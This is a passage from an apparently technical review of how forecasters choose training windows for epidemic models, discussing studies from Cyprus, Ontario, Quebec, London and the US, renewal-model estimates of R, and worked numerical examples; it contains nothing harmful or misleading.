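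In 2025, Komodromos and colleagues replaced daily updating with three fixed splits into training and test periods. They compared XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, with ARIMAX, which is ARIMA with extra inputs. The inputs included hospital data, restrictions and weather. In forecasts 14 and 21 days ahead, XGBoost did better during waves and ARIMAX did better outside them. In the split that tested the latest period, the 14-day MAE during the wave was 253 (32) for XGBoost and 397 for ARIMAX. Outside the wave, it was 136 (10) for XGBoost and 93 for ARIMAX.

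The neural network's advantage in waves was less clear in the split that tested the second half of the Omicron wave. Its MAE was 669, against 689 for ARIMAX, but its MAPE was higher, at 29.4% against 27.7%. Fixed splits also can't show how long a training window should be, because each model was trained on one stretch of data and not updated afterwards.

The most recent study, *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data* (Komodromos, Malialis and colleagues, 2026), added training data from other countries instead of from further back in time. It trained the same models either on Cyprus alone or on Cyprus together with other European countries, and tested both on Cyprus a week ahead. XGBoost's lowest MAE was 431 (8) with Cypriot data alone, using a 7-day look-back, and 361 (7) with the pooled data, using a 14-day look-back. With only Cypriot data,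 extending the look-back to 14 days raised the MAE from 431 to 461, presumably because there were too few rows to learn how useful the extra inputs were.

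## Ontario, 2020 to 2023: recent data, full history and explicit regimes

In the Cyprus experiments, a longer memory improved one version of the neural network and made another much worse, but several other settings also differed between the two. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting*, by Yushu Zou and colleagues at Public Health Ontario, contains a simpler test. They trained the same models on three lengths of history and compared the forecasts for the same two weeks. They used 190 weekly counts of confirmed COVID-19 cases in Ontario, from January 2020 to October 2023.

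### One, two or three periods of history

Zou and colleagues split the series into three periods: February 2020 to February 2021, March 2021 to February 2022, and March 2022 to October 2023. They trained ARIMA and XGBoost on the latest period alone, on the latest two, and on all three. Both models had the lowest MAPE with the latest period alone. Adding the middle period raised XGBoost's error the most.

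The latest period contains more than 80 weekly counts, and Zou and colleagues tested nothing shorter. Their result is evidence against using data from before March 2022, but it doesn't show that a window of a few weeks would do better. The comparison uses a single forecast date, and a two-week MAPE averages at most two errors, so one odd week could reverse the ranking. The paper shows these results only in a graph, without printing the errors. Zou and colleagues chose the periods after seeing the whole series, but that matters little here because any forecaster could see by October 2023 that conditions had changed in early 2022.

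Adding both the middle and oldest periods seems to have harmed XGBoost's forecasts less than adding the middle period alone. In Nocciola's simulations, the error also rose and then fell as older data were added to the fit, though with one forecast date the pattern could be chance.

### How ARIMA and trees use an old wave

ARIMA fits a few coefficients to the training data and applies them to the latest counts. An old wave can affect the forecast only by changing those coefficients, and it changes them little if rises and falls persisted about as much then as they do now.

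XGBoost builds its forecasts from regression trees. A tree sorts past weeks into groups by criteria such as whether the previous week's count was above 4,000, and its forecast is the average outcome of the group that the current week falls into. Boosting adds many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. An old week therefore has little effect on the forecast unless its inputs resemble the current week's, in which case it can matter a lot.

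Suppose five weeks in the latest period had about 5,000 cases each, and the count two weeks later averaged 4,800. A week just before the Omicron wave also had 5,000 cases, but the count two weeks later was 15,000. Averaging in that week raises the forecast from 4,800 to 6,500.

The middle period probably contained many such mismatches. Weekly cases were steady at just over 5,000 in early September 2021, according to the Government of Ontario (2021), and exceeded 90,000 in the first week of January 2022. Ontario also restricted PCR testing to high-risk groups at the end of December 2021, so the same number of reported cases represented more infections afterwards.

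Too short a history can also hurt tree models, because their forecasts cannot go far beyond the largest outcome in the training data unless they predict growth instead of counts. No XGBoost model of weekly counts could have forecast the January 2022 counts from earlier data, because all earlier counts were much lower. A model trained only on data from March 2022 onwards would have the same difficulty with another wave of that size, so the history that was best for forecasting two weeks in autumn 2023 may be a poor choice for the next large wave.

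### Turning points and longer horizons

Zou and colleagues also measured how quickly the models recover after cases peak or bottom out. They included a random forest, which averages many trees grown on random resamples of the data. They picked peaks and troughs, moved the next four weeks into the training set one at a time, and refitted the models after each. ARIMA's error fell quickly. The tree models changed more gradually, although XGBoost's error jumped at an intermediate step.

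ARIMA probably recovered more because of its new input data than because of refitting. When the training set is long, one new week changes the coefficients little. But that week also becomes the model's latest input, and after a peak it turns the most recent change from a rise into a fall. The test updates the training window and the look-back window together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

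It also doesn't account for the downside of responding quickly. Every date in the test was a real turning point, so a model that treated each one-week dip as the end of a wave would score well, even though many dips reverse a week later in live use. Zou and colleagues don't treat high sensitivity as good in itself, and they acknowledge that it can increase variance.

ARIMA lost accuracy faster than the tree models as the horizon grew from one to six weeks. We would expect this from the worked example, since ARIMA extends recent growth. A tree model's forecast stays within the range of past outcomes, which limits its error when growth stops.

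It is hard to tell from the published scores how large these differences were. Zou and colleagues rescaled the MAPEs within each period so that the best combination of model, horizon and responsiveness scored 0 and the worst scored 1, then averaged across periods. One very high MAPE can therefore make the other scores look alike. For example, MAPEs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 200% become 0, 0.05, 0.11 and 1. Without the 200%, the other three would score 0, 0.5 and 1.

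### Weights that depend on the horizon and the time since a turn

Since ARIMA did better soon after a turn and the trees did better further ahead, Zou and colleagues combined them. Their method, MLAMA, takes a weighted average of the ARIMA, random forest and XGBoost forecasts, much as a forecaster can average over window widths. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Each combination of horizon h and responsiveness setting r (the number of weeks added after a turning point) has its own set, which minimises

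Σ [(y − Σₘ wₘ ŷₘ)/y]²

where y is an observed count, ŷₘ is model m's forecast of it and wₘ is the weight on that model.

The weights should change with the horizon because the models' relative accuracy changes. Suppose two models have unrelated errors and their forecasts are too high as often as too low. The best weights are then inversely proportional to the models' mean squared relative errors. If ARIMA typically misses by 10% at one week and a tree model by 20%, ARIMA gets a weight of 80%. If ARIMA misses by 60% at six weeks and the tree model by 30%, ARIMA gets 20%.

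MLAMA had the lowest rescaled error at every horizon plotted, and was among the lowest across the responsiveness settings. But it has two free weights for each combination of six horizons and four settings, and estimating these 48 weights from one series with a few turning points risks overfitting. Zou and colleagues also don't describe a later test period for the combined forecasts. If they scored MLAMA on the same forecasts that determined its weights, it would almost certainly have the lowest error, which was also the problem with SELECT in Japan. They also haven't compared it with a simple average, which beat accuracy-based weights after a late break in Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations.

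In live use, the weights also can't depend on the number of weeks since a turning point, because nobody knows yet whether or when one has happened. The MLAMA software counts weeks from a baseline date instead, but the retrospective results don't show how accurate that version is.

### Sorting old data by regime

Dropping old data makes sense if the old conditions will not return, but some do return because epidemics alternate between quiet periods and waves. A regime-switching model keeps the full history and divides it into regimes, with separate coefficients for each.

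In a Markov-switching model, the regime is hidden, and the chance of moving to another regime depends only on the current one. *Improved Disease Outbreak Detection from Out-of-sequence measurements Using Markov-switching Fixed-lag Particle Filters* (2025) uses two regimes, outbreak and no outbreak. If an outbreak week has a 90% chance of being followed by another, outbreaks last ten weeks on average. The forecaster estimates the probability of each regime from the data and weights each regime's forecast by its probability.

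In the worked example, suppose the model has learned from earlier waves that growth is either −0.03 or +0.07 a day, and that on the day of the jump it gives the outbreak regime a probability of 2%. With daily noise of 0.10, a typical day at the new growth rate multiplies the odds of an outbreak by about 1.65. If we ignore the chance of further switches, the probability reaches about 40% after one week and 96% after two. The estimated growth rate is about +0.01 after one week and +0.066 after two, compared with −0.005 and +0.02 for the 28-day sliding window. In quiet times, the model stays nearly as accurate as the full-history forecast because the outbreak probability stays low.

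This speed depends on the new wave resembling an old one. If a variant spreads at 0.12 a day, the model will at first forecast growth of 0.07 and will need new data to learn the higher rate, as a sliding-window model does.

Douwes-Schultz, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *A three-state coupled Markov switching model for COVID-19 outbreaks across Quebec*, applied the idea to weekly admissions at 30 hospitals. Their regimes were absence, endemic and outbreak. In the endemic and outbreak regimes, expected admissions depended on the previous week's admissions, more strongly during outbreaks. An outbreak could become more likely when neighbouring areas had outbreaks or a new variant arrived. Such models can switch regimes from week to week, so the researchers set a minimum duration for the endemic and outbreak regimes by adding copies of each that the model must pass through in order. In Singapore,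 Lim, Dickens and colleagues (2020), in *Inference on dengue epidemics with Bayesian regime switching models*, used separate autoregressions for the epidemic and endemic phases of dengue, which suits the method because its epidemics recur.

*Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models* (Boot and Pick, 2016) lists studies of exchange rates, US output and unemployment in which such models fit past data well but forecast worse than simple benchmarks. The standard method estimates each regime's coefficients only from data assigned to that regime, which discards the rest much as a post-break window does. If the regimes are known, the problem is the same as a break with a known date, except for the order of the observations, and giving some weight to data from the other regime reduces the error. With 50 observations, five of them from the current regime, and regimes that differ by one standard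 deviation of the noise, the best weights cut the expected squared error by 2.7%. Boot and Pick found larger gains when the weights also allowed for uncertainty about which regime each observation belonged to.

### Forecast tests in Rio de Janeiro and London

The best forecasting evidence for regime models of infections comes from counts with many zeros. *A Comparison between Markov Switching Zero-inflated and Hurdle Models* (2023) tested such models on weekly counts from districts of Rio de Janeiro. The researchers refitted two switching models and three without switching on all earlier data at each of 101 successive forecast origins. Both switching models beat the other three at every horizon from one to four weeks. In small districts, much of the difficulty is telling whether the disease is present at all, so the result may not apply to a province with thousands of cases a week.

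Congdon (2022), in *A Model for Highly Fluctuating Spatio-Temporal Infection Data*, tested a smoother kind of switching on COVID-19. Each week has a weight between 0 and 1 that mixes a stable regime, in which the coefficient on last week's cases stays below 1, with an explosive regime, in which it can exceed 1. Congdon fitted the model to 95 weeks of data from 32 London boroughs and forecast the next week, just after the Omicron peak. Two versions without switching forecast about 193,000 cases and two with switching about 163,000; the outcome was 155,181. Before the Alpha peak in 144 areas of Southeast England, the forecasts were about 195,000 without switching and 202,000 to 204,000 with it; the outcome was 210,099.

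These are only two forecast weeks, both at dramatic moments that favour a flexible model. The forecasts also carry the latest week's mixture forward. Congdon can estimate that mixture from a single week because all the areas share it, so their data can be pooled.

### A regime model for Ontario's daily cases

Mossop and Choudhury (2026), in *Regime-aware causal Bayesian forecasting for non-stationary time series*, modelled regimes in Ontario's daily cases, with a stated data range of 13 March to 17 November 2020. Their method, CaReBayes, has four steps:

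1. Split the training data into regimes, using an algorithm that tests which of yesterday's variables are still linked to today's after accounting for the others.
2. Fit a separate autoregression for each regime, using only the linked variables.
3. Find the regime whose model made the smallest squared errors over the latest w days.
4. Forecast with that regime's model.

Step 3 again requires choosing a window. In one simulation with two similar regimes, classification was correct 65% of the time using a single day's error and 91% of the time using 35 days. When the regimes were very different, five days were enough for 99% accuracy.

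For Ontario, Mossop and Choudhury forecast one day ahead over the last 50 days. They compared CaReBayes with a vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from the previous day's values of all the variables, and with a Markov-switching version of that model.

| Model | MAE, cases per day | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| CaReBayes | 98.60 | 117.64 |
| Vector autoregression | 115.86 | 144.58 |
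| Markov-switching vector autoregression | 125.91 | 160.02 |

CaReBayes had a 15% lower error than the plain autoregression, but it didn't switch regimes during the test. The algorithm found one change, on 10 July, and assigned the whole test period to the regime that began then. Its forecasts therefore came from a model fitted to the 81 days from 10 July to 28 September, while the plain autoregression used all 200 days of training data. The test in effect compared a post-break window with the full history.

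The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the window, because the two models used different inputs. CaReBayes forecast cases from the previous day's cases and two measures of mobility, at transit stations and workplaces, whereas the plain autoregression had nine variables. Having fewer inputs may explain the gain as well as the shorter history does. Fitting the plain autoregression to the same 81 days would have helped to separate the two explanations. A forecast that repeats the previous day's count would also have been a useful benchmark, since Mossop and Choudhury describe their own forecasts as dominated by persistence.

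The stated dates conflict with the vaccination data. The data summary lists a maximum of 10.5 million fully vaccinated people, but Ontario gave its first vaccinations on 14 December 2020, and the second doses followed three weeks later, according to UHN (2021), the Toronto hospital network that gave them. Public Health Ontario's *Confirmed Cases of COVID-19 Following Vaccination in Ontario* (2021) counted 10.3 million fully vaccinated people by 18 September 2021, so the vaccination figures must run to at least that month.

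The case figures do fit 2020. They average 396 a day with a maximum of 1,599, while the Government of Ontario's *COVID-19 in Ontario* (2021) reports 581,231 cases by 21 September 2021, or about 1,000 a day since March 2020. Mossop and Choudhury may have summarised a longer vaccination file than they used in the models, which would be harmless. But if they entered the 2021 vaccination numbers into the regressions alongside the 2020 cases, the benchmarks had a meaningless input that CaReBayes left out of its case forecasts, and part of CaReBayes's advantage could come from that error.

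## Renewal and SIR models: choosing the window by past forecast errors

The Ontario regressions can fit any pattern in the counts. Epidemiologists often use a stricter model with a single coefficient, the reproduction number R, which is the average number of people one case infects. They still have to decide how many recent days to estimate R from. One method, from 2020, picks the number of days that would have given the best forecasts of the epidemic so far.

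### A regression with one coefficient

The renewal model assumes that today's new cases were infected by recent cases:

I(t) ~ Poisson(R × Λ(t)), with Λ(t) = w₁I(t−1) + w₂I(t−2) + …

I(t) is the number of new cases on day t, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of infections that people pass on one day, two days and more after catching the disease. The researcher treats these shares as known and uses them to weight recent cases, whose sum is the total infectiousness, Λ(t). Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* that this model is a Poisson regression with one input, Λ, and no constant.

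R changes during an epidemic, so the usual method assumes that it was constant only over the last k days and estimates it as the number of cases in those days divided by the sum of Λ over the same days. If 120 people fell ill and the Λ values add up to 100, the estimate of R is 1.2. These k days are the sliding training window, because R is estimated from them. Some papers call them the look-back window, but that is the period of past cases that enter Λ.

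EpiEstim, the most common software for this, adds a prior distribution for R, a gamma distribution with shape a and scale c. If the window holds i cases and its Λ values sum to λ, the updated distribution of R is also a gamma, with mean

(a + i)/(1/c + λ)

The defaults are a = 1 and c = 5, so the prior matters only when there are few cases. For the next day, the model multiplies this mean by the new Λ, which is already known, to get a forecast M. The uncertainty about R turns the Poisson distribution into a negative binomial with variance

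M(1 + M/(a + i))

M alone is the Poisson variance. The extra part comes from not knowing R exactly, and it shrinks as the window gathers more cases.

EpiEstim's default window is one week because shorter windows make the estimates jump around and reporting often drops at weekends, according to *Time-varying reproductive number estimation for practical application in structured populations*. *Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?* (Brockhaus, Wolffram and colleagues, 2023) reports that in Germany, four teams published daily COVID-19 estimates with this method, using windows of 1, 3, 4 and 7 days. It found that such choices can affect the results as much as the statistical method does. *Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the 2025 to 2026 season* used a 14-day window on counts already smoothed with a 14-day rolling mean, so each estimate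 drew on 27 days of data.

### Accumulated prediction error

Parag and Donnelly (2020) proposed a rule for choosing k in *Using information theory to optimise epidemic models for real-time prediction and estimation*. It has four steps:

1. For each candidate k, go back to an early day, estimate R from the k days up to it, and forecast the next day's cases.
2. Look up the probability that the forecast gave to the count that followed, and take its negative logarithm. This is the score, and a low one is good.
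3. Repeat for every later day up to the present and add up the scores.
4. Keep the k with the lowest total, and use it for the next forecast.

The accumulated prediction error is the total of a window's past forecast errors. Choosing the window this way is a form of the cross-validation described earlier, with the whole epidemic so far as the evaluation period. The method scores the entire forecast distribution, so a confident forecast that turns out wrong adds more to the total than an uncertain one.

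In an invented example, the daily counts of new cases over ten days are 10, 10, 10, 10, 8, 8, 10, 16, 22 and 32, so growth picks up around day 8. Suppose that people pass on half of their infections after one day and half after two, which is unrealistically fast but makes Λ the average of the previous two counts. To forecast day 7 with k = 2, the forecaster uses days 5 and 6, which have 16 cases in total and Λ values of 10 and 9. The estimate of R is (1 + 16)/(0.2 + 19) = 0.885. Day 7 has a Λ of 8, so the forecast is 0.885 × 8 = 7.1 cases.

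The probability of seeing y cases is

C(α + y − 1, y) × (1 − p)^α × p^y

where C is the number of combinations, α = a + i and p = Λ/(Λ + 1/c + λ). Here α = 17 and p = 8/27.2, so the probability of the 10 cases that occurred is 6.9%, and its negative logarithm is 2.67. With k = 4 the forecast is 7.6 cases, the probability is 8.3% and the score is 2.49.

| Day | New cases | Λ | Forecast, k = 2 | Score, k = 2 | Forecast, k = 4 | Score, k = 4 |
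|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 8 | 7.1 | 2.67 | 7.6 | 2.49 |
| 8 | 16 | 9 | 9.9 | 3.58 | 9.0 | 4.22 |
| 9 | 22 | 13 | 20.4 | 2.80 | 15.4 | 3.55 |
| 10 | 32 | 19 | 33.4 | 2.97 | 27.6 | 3.10 |
| Total | | | | 12.0 | | 13.4 |

The rule would pick the four-day window after day 7 and the two-day window from day 8 on. By day 10 the gap is 1.33, so the joint probability of the four observed counts was e^1.33, or about 3.8, times as high under the two-day window as under the four-day window.

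### Simulated outbreaks, influenza in 1918 and SARS in 2003

Parag and Donnelly first tested the rule on simulated epidemics of 200 days, with R constant, seasonal or changed by control measures. They tried every window length k from 2 days to half the length of the series. Windows that were too long gave biased forecasts and intervals that were too narrow, while windows that were too short made the estimates of R fluctuate at random. The k with the lowest accumulated error also came close to minimising the share of counts outside the 95% forecast intervals.

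They then simulated 1,000 outbreaks of 150 days in each of four scenarios where R jumped up or down. The chosen k grew while R was stable and dropped sharply after a jump. The drop was least visible when an already growing outbreak began to grow faster, since that barely changes the shape of the case curve.

The rule responds surprisingly fast for one that weights every past day equally, probably because penalties are large when there are many cases. If a long window forecasts 400 cases and only 200 occur, the penalty under a Poisson distribution is about 65, compared with 3.6 for a forecast of 200. In a calm period with steady counts, a seven-day window beats a two-day window by only about 0.14 a day, so one bad day can outweigh more than a year of calm ones. But every penalty stays in the total, so a large jump can keep the rule on a short window long after a longer one has become better.

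Parag and Donnelly applied the rule to real daily counts from the 1918 influenza pandemic in Baltimore and from SARS in Hong Kong in 2003. The rule gave a window of k = 2 days for both. With this window, the 95% intervals contained 8 to 10% more of the daily counts than with the usual seven days. The seven-day forecasts were too low around the influenza peak, were wrong about the SARS peak, and predicted several SARS peaks that did not happen.

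Two details weaken this result. Each forecast used only earlier counts, but Parag and Donnelly picked k = 2 from the complete series and then compared its coverage with that of k = 7 on the same days, so the comparison slightly overstates the gain. They also allowed no window shorter than 2, so the best window may be even shorter, or something other than changes in R may be driving the choice.

### Noisy estimates and the Poisson assumption

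The two-day windows forecast better, but they made the estimates of R change implausibly fast from day to day and probably overstated how contagious both diseases were at their peaks. Parag and Donnelly suspected outliers in the data, partly because researchers had reconstructed the Baltimore counts from patients' memories. When they replaced the counts with five-day moving averages, the rule still chose k = 2.

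That check is weaker than it looks because five-day averages on consecutive days share four of their five counts, so today's average is a very good forecast of tomorrow's even if R is constant. Smoothing the data therefore favours short windows. A two-day window on the smoothed data also covers six days of the original counts.

Parag and Donnelly favor the explanation that case counts are not Poisson distributed. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so a day with 5,000 expected cases should have between about 4,860 and 5,140 cases 95% of the time. Superspreading and irregular reporting make real counts vary much more. Němcová and colleagues show how assuming Poisson counts affects estimates of R. The standard error is then R divided by the square root of the number of cases in the window. At 5,000 cases a day, that is about 1% of R for a two-day window and 0.5% for a seven-day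 window, so a longer window seems to add almost no precision.

Under a negative binomial model whose variance grows with the square of the mean, the standard error for a k-day window is instead about R/√(ψk), where ψ is lower when counts are more variable. If daily counts typically miss their expected value by about 32% (ψ = 10), the standard error is 22% of R with two days and 12% with seven, however many cases there are, so extra days are valuable. Under the Poisson assumption, only changes in R can explain the same 32% swings, which pushes the rule towards very short windows.

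Němcová and colleagues also measured how overconfident the Poisson intervals are. In simulated epidemics with a constant R of 1.5 and a variance only 1.5 times the mean, the 90% intervals contained the true R 82% of the time. If the variance were four times the mean, their formula gives 67% coverage for a 95% interval. One of their remedies, quasi-Poisson regression, widens the intervals but can't be used to calculate accumulated prediction error because it doesn't define a full probability distribution. That calculation is possible with a negative binomial model, and Parag and Donnelly said they planned to extend their method to one.

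In the simulations in *Estimating the Instantaneous Reproduction Number With Imperfect Data* (2023), the best window length also depended on noise. A one-day window gave the most accurate estimates of R when reporting was simple, but a seven-day window was as good, and in one scenario better, when reporting patterns added a lot of noise. The windows were centred on the day being estimated and used later counts, so these results show how accurately R can be estimated in hindsight, not in a live forecast.

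### How soon a short window can show a rise

Even with the right k, a rise in R is hard to detect early when cases are few. If the renewal model is correct and every case is reported, the standard error of R is about √(R/λ), where λ is the sum of Λ over the window. If Λ is 4 a day between waves and R rises to 1.5, a two-day window has a λ of 8 and a standard error of 0.43, so 1.5 is barely more than one standard error above 1. With Λ at 400 a day, the standard error is 0.04 and the rise is obvious. A longer window would reduce the standard error but bring back the bias from older days.

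In *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, Parag and Donnelly (2022) measured the resulting delay. They simulated 1,000 epidemics for each of five diseases, with R rising or falling past 1 at various speeds, and compared when a real-time estimate and an estimate based on the full curve first detected the change. The real-time estimate lagged 5 to 10 times longer for rises than for falls, and its lag for rises was about the average time between one infection and the next. Control measures usually start when there are many cases, so their effect shows up quickly.

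These simulations used EpiFilter instead of a sliding window. EpiFilter lets R take small random steps each day, much like the drifting growth rate in the worked example. The limit therefore comes from the low counts, and a better rule for choosing k can't remove it. A rise in one region or age group is even harder to spot when the counts also include groups where cases are falling, and so is a new variant that starts as a small share of a large number of cases. Parag and Donnelly (2022) conclude that better surveillance data, such as wastewater measurements, would help more than better models of case counts, and that reacting early to a suspected rise may be worth some false alarms. Their simulated counts were perfectly reported, so real delays are longer.

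### Averaging over k instead of choosing it

The main later extension, Steyn and Parag's (2025) *Robust uncertainty quantification in popular estimators of the instantaneous reproduction number*, uses the same scores to average over windows instead of choosing one. It weights the distribution of R from each window length k, from 1 to 30 days, by the probability that k gave to the past counts. In the invented example, the weights would be 79% for the two-day window and 21% for the four-day window. When two windows have forecast about equally well, the average includes the disagreement between them, which choosing one window would leave out.

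Their k, unlike the k in the 2020 paper, includes the day being forecast among the days on which R is constant, so a forecast with k = 3 uses two days of data.

In a simulated epidemic where R rose and fell in a regular wave, EpiEstim's default 95% intervals contained the true R only 8.9% of the time, compared with 81.1% after averaging. When R changed in steps, the figures were 74.4% and 94.4%. EpiEstim's intervals also got worse as case numbers increased, because more cases make the intervals narrower without correcting the false assumption that R was constant over the window.

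Steyn and Parag then applied both versions to the Delta outbreak in Auckland, New Zealand, from August to December 2021. On 13 September, the government announced that R was consistently below 1 and that it would relax restrictions on 21 September. The averaged version's central estimate rose above 1 that same day, 17 days before the default version's did on 30 September. However, the whole 95% interval first lay above 1 on 30 September for the averaged version and on 1 October for the default. The averaged version's earlier signal was informative, but a government acting on it would have relied on an estimate that could easily have been noise.

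Almost all the weight in Auckland went to k = 2, which means forecasting from a single day. Steyn and Parag had first smoothed the counts with a five-day moving average, which probably explains some of this preference for short windows. They acknowledge two other limits of the method, which assumes Poisson noise and assumes that the best amount of smoothing stays the same throughout an epidemic. They measured accuracy on observed cases with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. Averaging improved this score in all but one of their real datasets.

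*Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) describes several methods that have no window and instead estimate from the data how smoothly R changes. EpiNow2, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for its published influenza estimates, treats log R as a random smooth curve and also models reporting delays. *EpiLPS* builds the curve from short polynomial pieces and penalises bends. It had less bias than EpiEstim in the paper's simulations. Steyn and Parag write that such methods often outperform EpiEstim, but they value the sliding window because it is easy to interpret and quick to compute.

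### Weekly forecasts of deaths in 81 countries

Bhatia, Parag and colleagues at Imperial College London published weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths from 8 March to 29 November 2020. The forecasts combined three models, one of which chose its window by accumulated prediction error over each country's whole series. In *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends* (2023), they reported that the combined one-week forecasts missed daily deaths by 40% on average.

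They also compared the forecasts with repeating the average of the last ten days. The combined model had the lower error in 74% of the weeks when the epidemic was clearly growing and in 77% of the weeks when it was clearly shrinking. When growth was only likely, repeating the average was better in 69% of weeks. They published scores only for the three models together, so how much the choice of window contributed is unknown.

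For forecasts up to four weeks ahead, Bhatia and colleagues chose the window differently. Starting from the latest estimate of R, they stepped back one week at a time for as long as the earlier week's 95% interval overlapped the latest one. They then drew values of R from all those weeks, giving older weeks less weight, and tuned the rate at which the weights decayed using the previous week's forecast error. The window therefore covers many weeks in a stable period and shrinks to one after a clear change. The rule has the advantage of needing no fixed k, but in countries with few deaths the intervals are wide and overlap easily, so it would keep old weeks even after R had changed. The average forecast error rose from 40% in the first week to 260% in the fourth, and a few very large errors caused much of the increase.

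### TW-SIR: refitting an SIR model every day

The same idea applies to an SIR model, in which infected people infect others at a rate β and recover or die at a rate γ. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at β − γ a day, so estimating the two rates from a short window is close to estimating a growth rate.

In *TW-SIR*, Liao, Lan and colleagues (2020) re-estimated β and γ every day from the latest W days, unlike the frozen SEAIRD model. They then used a quadratic regression to predict the next values of β/γ and β − γ from the current ones, and converted the predictions back into β and γ. They chose W by trying windows from 3 to 30 days and keeping the one with the lowest average percentage error over the record.

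| Epidemic | Chosen window |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 in China | 7 days |
| COVID-19 in South Korea | 7 days |
| COVID-19 in Brazil | 6 days |
| COVID-19 in Germany | 6 days |
| COVID-19 in France | 5 days |
| COVID-19 in Italy | 4 days |
| COVID-19 in Spain | 4 days |
| SARS in Beijing, 2003 | 7 days |

The COVID-19 data ran from early 2020 to 2 July and covered little more than one wave per country. R fell quickly as lockdowns began, which favours short windows. Liao and colleagues also picked a single W for each country after seeing the whole period, and the differences between 4 and 7 days may be chance.

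For Italy, the next-day forecasts were within 5% of the actual number of infections, but as in the Cyprus compartmental model, this was the total number of people currently infected, which is easier to forecast than new cases. The estimates of R were less convincing. Their averages between January and July ranged from 2.3 in China to 5.1 in Brazil, but single days reached values above 40 in every country. Few people have recovered at the start of an outbreak, so γ is close to zero, and dividing β by it gives absurdly high values. A window of 4 to 7 days contains too little data to prevent this.

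### A window that resizes itself

Valeriano, Cintra and colleagues (2022) let the window's width change during the epidemic. In *Sequential time-window learning with approximate Bayesian computation*, they fitted a compartmental model that included exposed people and deaths to cumulative cases and deaths in Brazil and six other countries. Each new window ended five days later than the last. If the model fitted the latest window at least as well as the one before, the next window was five days longer; otherwise, it was five days shorter. The width could range from 10 to 50 days.

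While the fit keeps improving, each step moves the end of the window forward five days and leaves the start in place, as in an expanding window. When the fit gets worse, the start jumps forward ten days. Going from the widest window to the narrowest takes eight steps, or 40 days, which is slow for a new variant. The rule also chooses widths by how well the model fitted past data, not by how well it forecast. Parag and Donnelly warn that choosing k by fit always favours the smallest window, because a flexible model can follow noise. Valeriano and colleagues avoid this by comparing each fit with the previous one and setting a minimum width of 10 days.

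They also used the probability distribution estimated for the model's parameters in each window as the starting assumption for the next, instead of starting afresh with all values in a wide range equally likely. This cut the error on the fitted days by a factor of about 100 and the error of the 10-day forecasts by a factor of about 10. Gaps that large suggest that the fresh starts often failed to find good parameter values with the 1,000 accepted samples they used. If so, the improvement reflects a better search for parameters more than the value of old data.

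Starting each fit from the previous one also lets data influence the model after they have left the window, as in the Cyprus network, which kept its weights from day to day. With a 30-day window that moves five days at a time, each day is in six successive fits. Because each fit builds on the last, the model counts the same evidence several times, and its uncertainty will be too small.

Valeriano and colleagues compared resized windows with fixed ones and found similar results. They recommend resizing mainly because the forecaster doesn't have to pick a width in advance, although the rule still requires a minimum, a maximum and a step size.

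## United States: training windows for pooled regressions and forecast ensembles

The renewal and SIR models estimate their rates from one place at a time, so a window of a few days leaves them very little data. Pooling means fitting a single regression to data from many places at once. In 2020, it allowed the Delphi research group at Carnegie Mellon University to train on only two or three weeks of data.

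### Thousands of rows from a short window

In *Can Symptoms Surveys Improve COVID-19 Forecasts?*, Tibshirani (2020) predicted case rates in 440 US counties 7 and 14 days ahead, using the same past case rates as McDonald and colleagues. Training on the latest 14 days in all the counties gave more than 6,000 rows, about as many as McDonald and colleagues got from 21 days and 306 hospital regions. McDonald and colleagues refitted their model for every forecast date in case conditions had changed. Neither study tried another window width.

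The extra rows from pooling matter most for forecasts that state a range. McDonald and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each of seven quantiles, including the level that only 2.5% of outcomes should fall below. On average, one region's 21 rows would contain about 0.5 outcomes below that level, too few to estimate it, while the 6,426 pooled rows would contain about 160.

Pooling adds training rows but not more recent ones. For a 21-day forecast, the latest training row pairs today's case rate with inputs at least 21 days old, and the "21-day" window uses 56 days of data.

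The growth-rate model from the worked example shows how much pooling can help. Suppose that N regions have the same growth rate, that the daily noise in each has variance σ², and that the noise in any two regions on the same day has a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average over w days and N regions is

(σ²/w) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If errors are uncorrelated across the 306 regions, pooling makes the variance of the estimate 306 times lower than for one region. With a correlation of 0.1, the variance is only about 10 times lower, because errors shared by every region, such as those from a holiday, do not average out. A pooled 7-day window is then about as steady as a 68-day window for one region. If the growth rate also drifts in the same way everywhere, pooling reduces the best window width from 17 days to about 6.

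### What pooling assumes

Regions rarely share one growth rate. If cases are falling in one region and rising in another, the average growth rate is wrong for both. An autoregression uses each region's recent growth as an input, so pooling assumes only that rises and falls tend to continue to the same extent everywhere. McDonald and colleagues used cases per 100,000 people to put large and small places on the same scale.

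Differences in population still cause problems. The smallest hospital region has about 125,000 people, and the one containing Los Angeles has more than 10 million. At 20 daily cases per 100,000 people, the small region reports 175 cases a week and Los Angeles 14,000 or more. If the counts are Poisson distributed, random variation is about 8% in the small region and 1% in Los Angeles. A 10% weekly rise could easily be chance in the small region but not in Los Angeles, so the best coefficients differ. Shared coefficients also give both regions equally wide forecast ranges at the same case rates, and these ranges will tend to be too narrow for the small region and too wide for Los Angeles.

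Some of the extra inputs that McDonald and colleagues tested are also hard to compare between places. Google scales its search data separately for each region, and insurance claims depend on the insurers' local market share. The researchers expected location-specific effects to improve the models that use these inputs.

Pooling helps most when regions are at different stages of a wave, because three weeks of data then contain rises, peaks and declines. If a new variant speeds up growth everywhere at once, every region's older rows become outdated, and adding regions doesn't reduce the resulting bias. Even in 2020, the median forecasts tended to be too low when cases were rising and too high when they were falling.

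### Checks that kept the 21-day window

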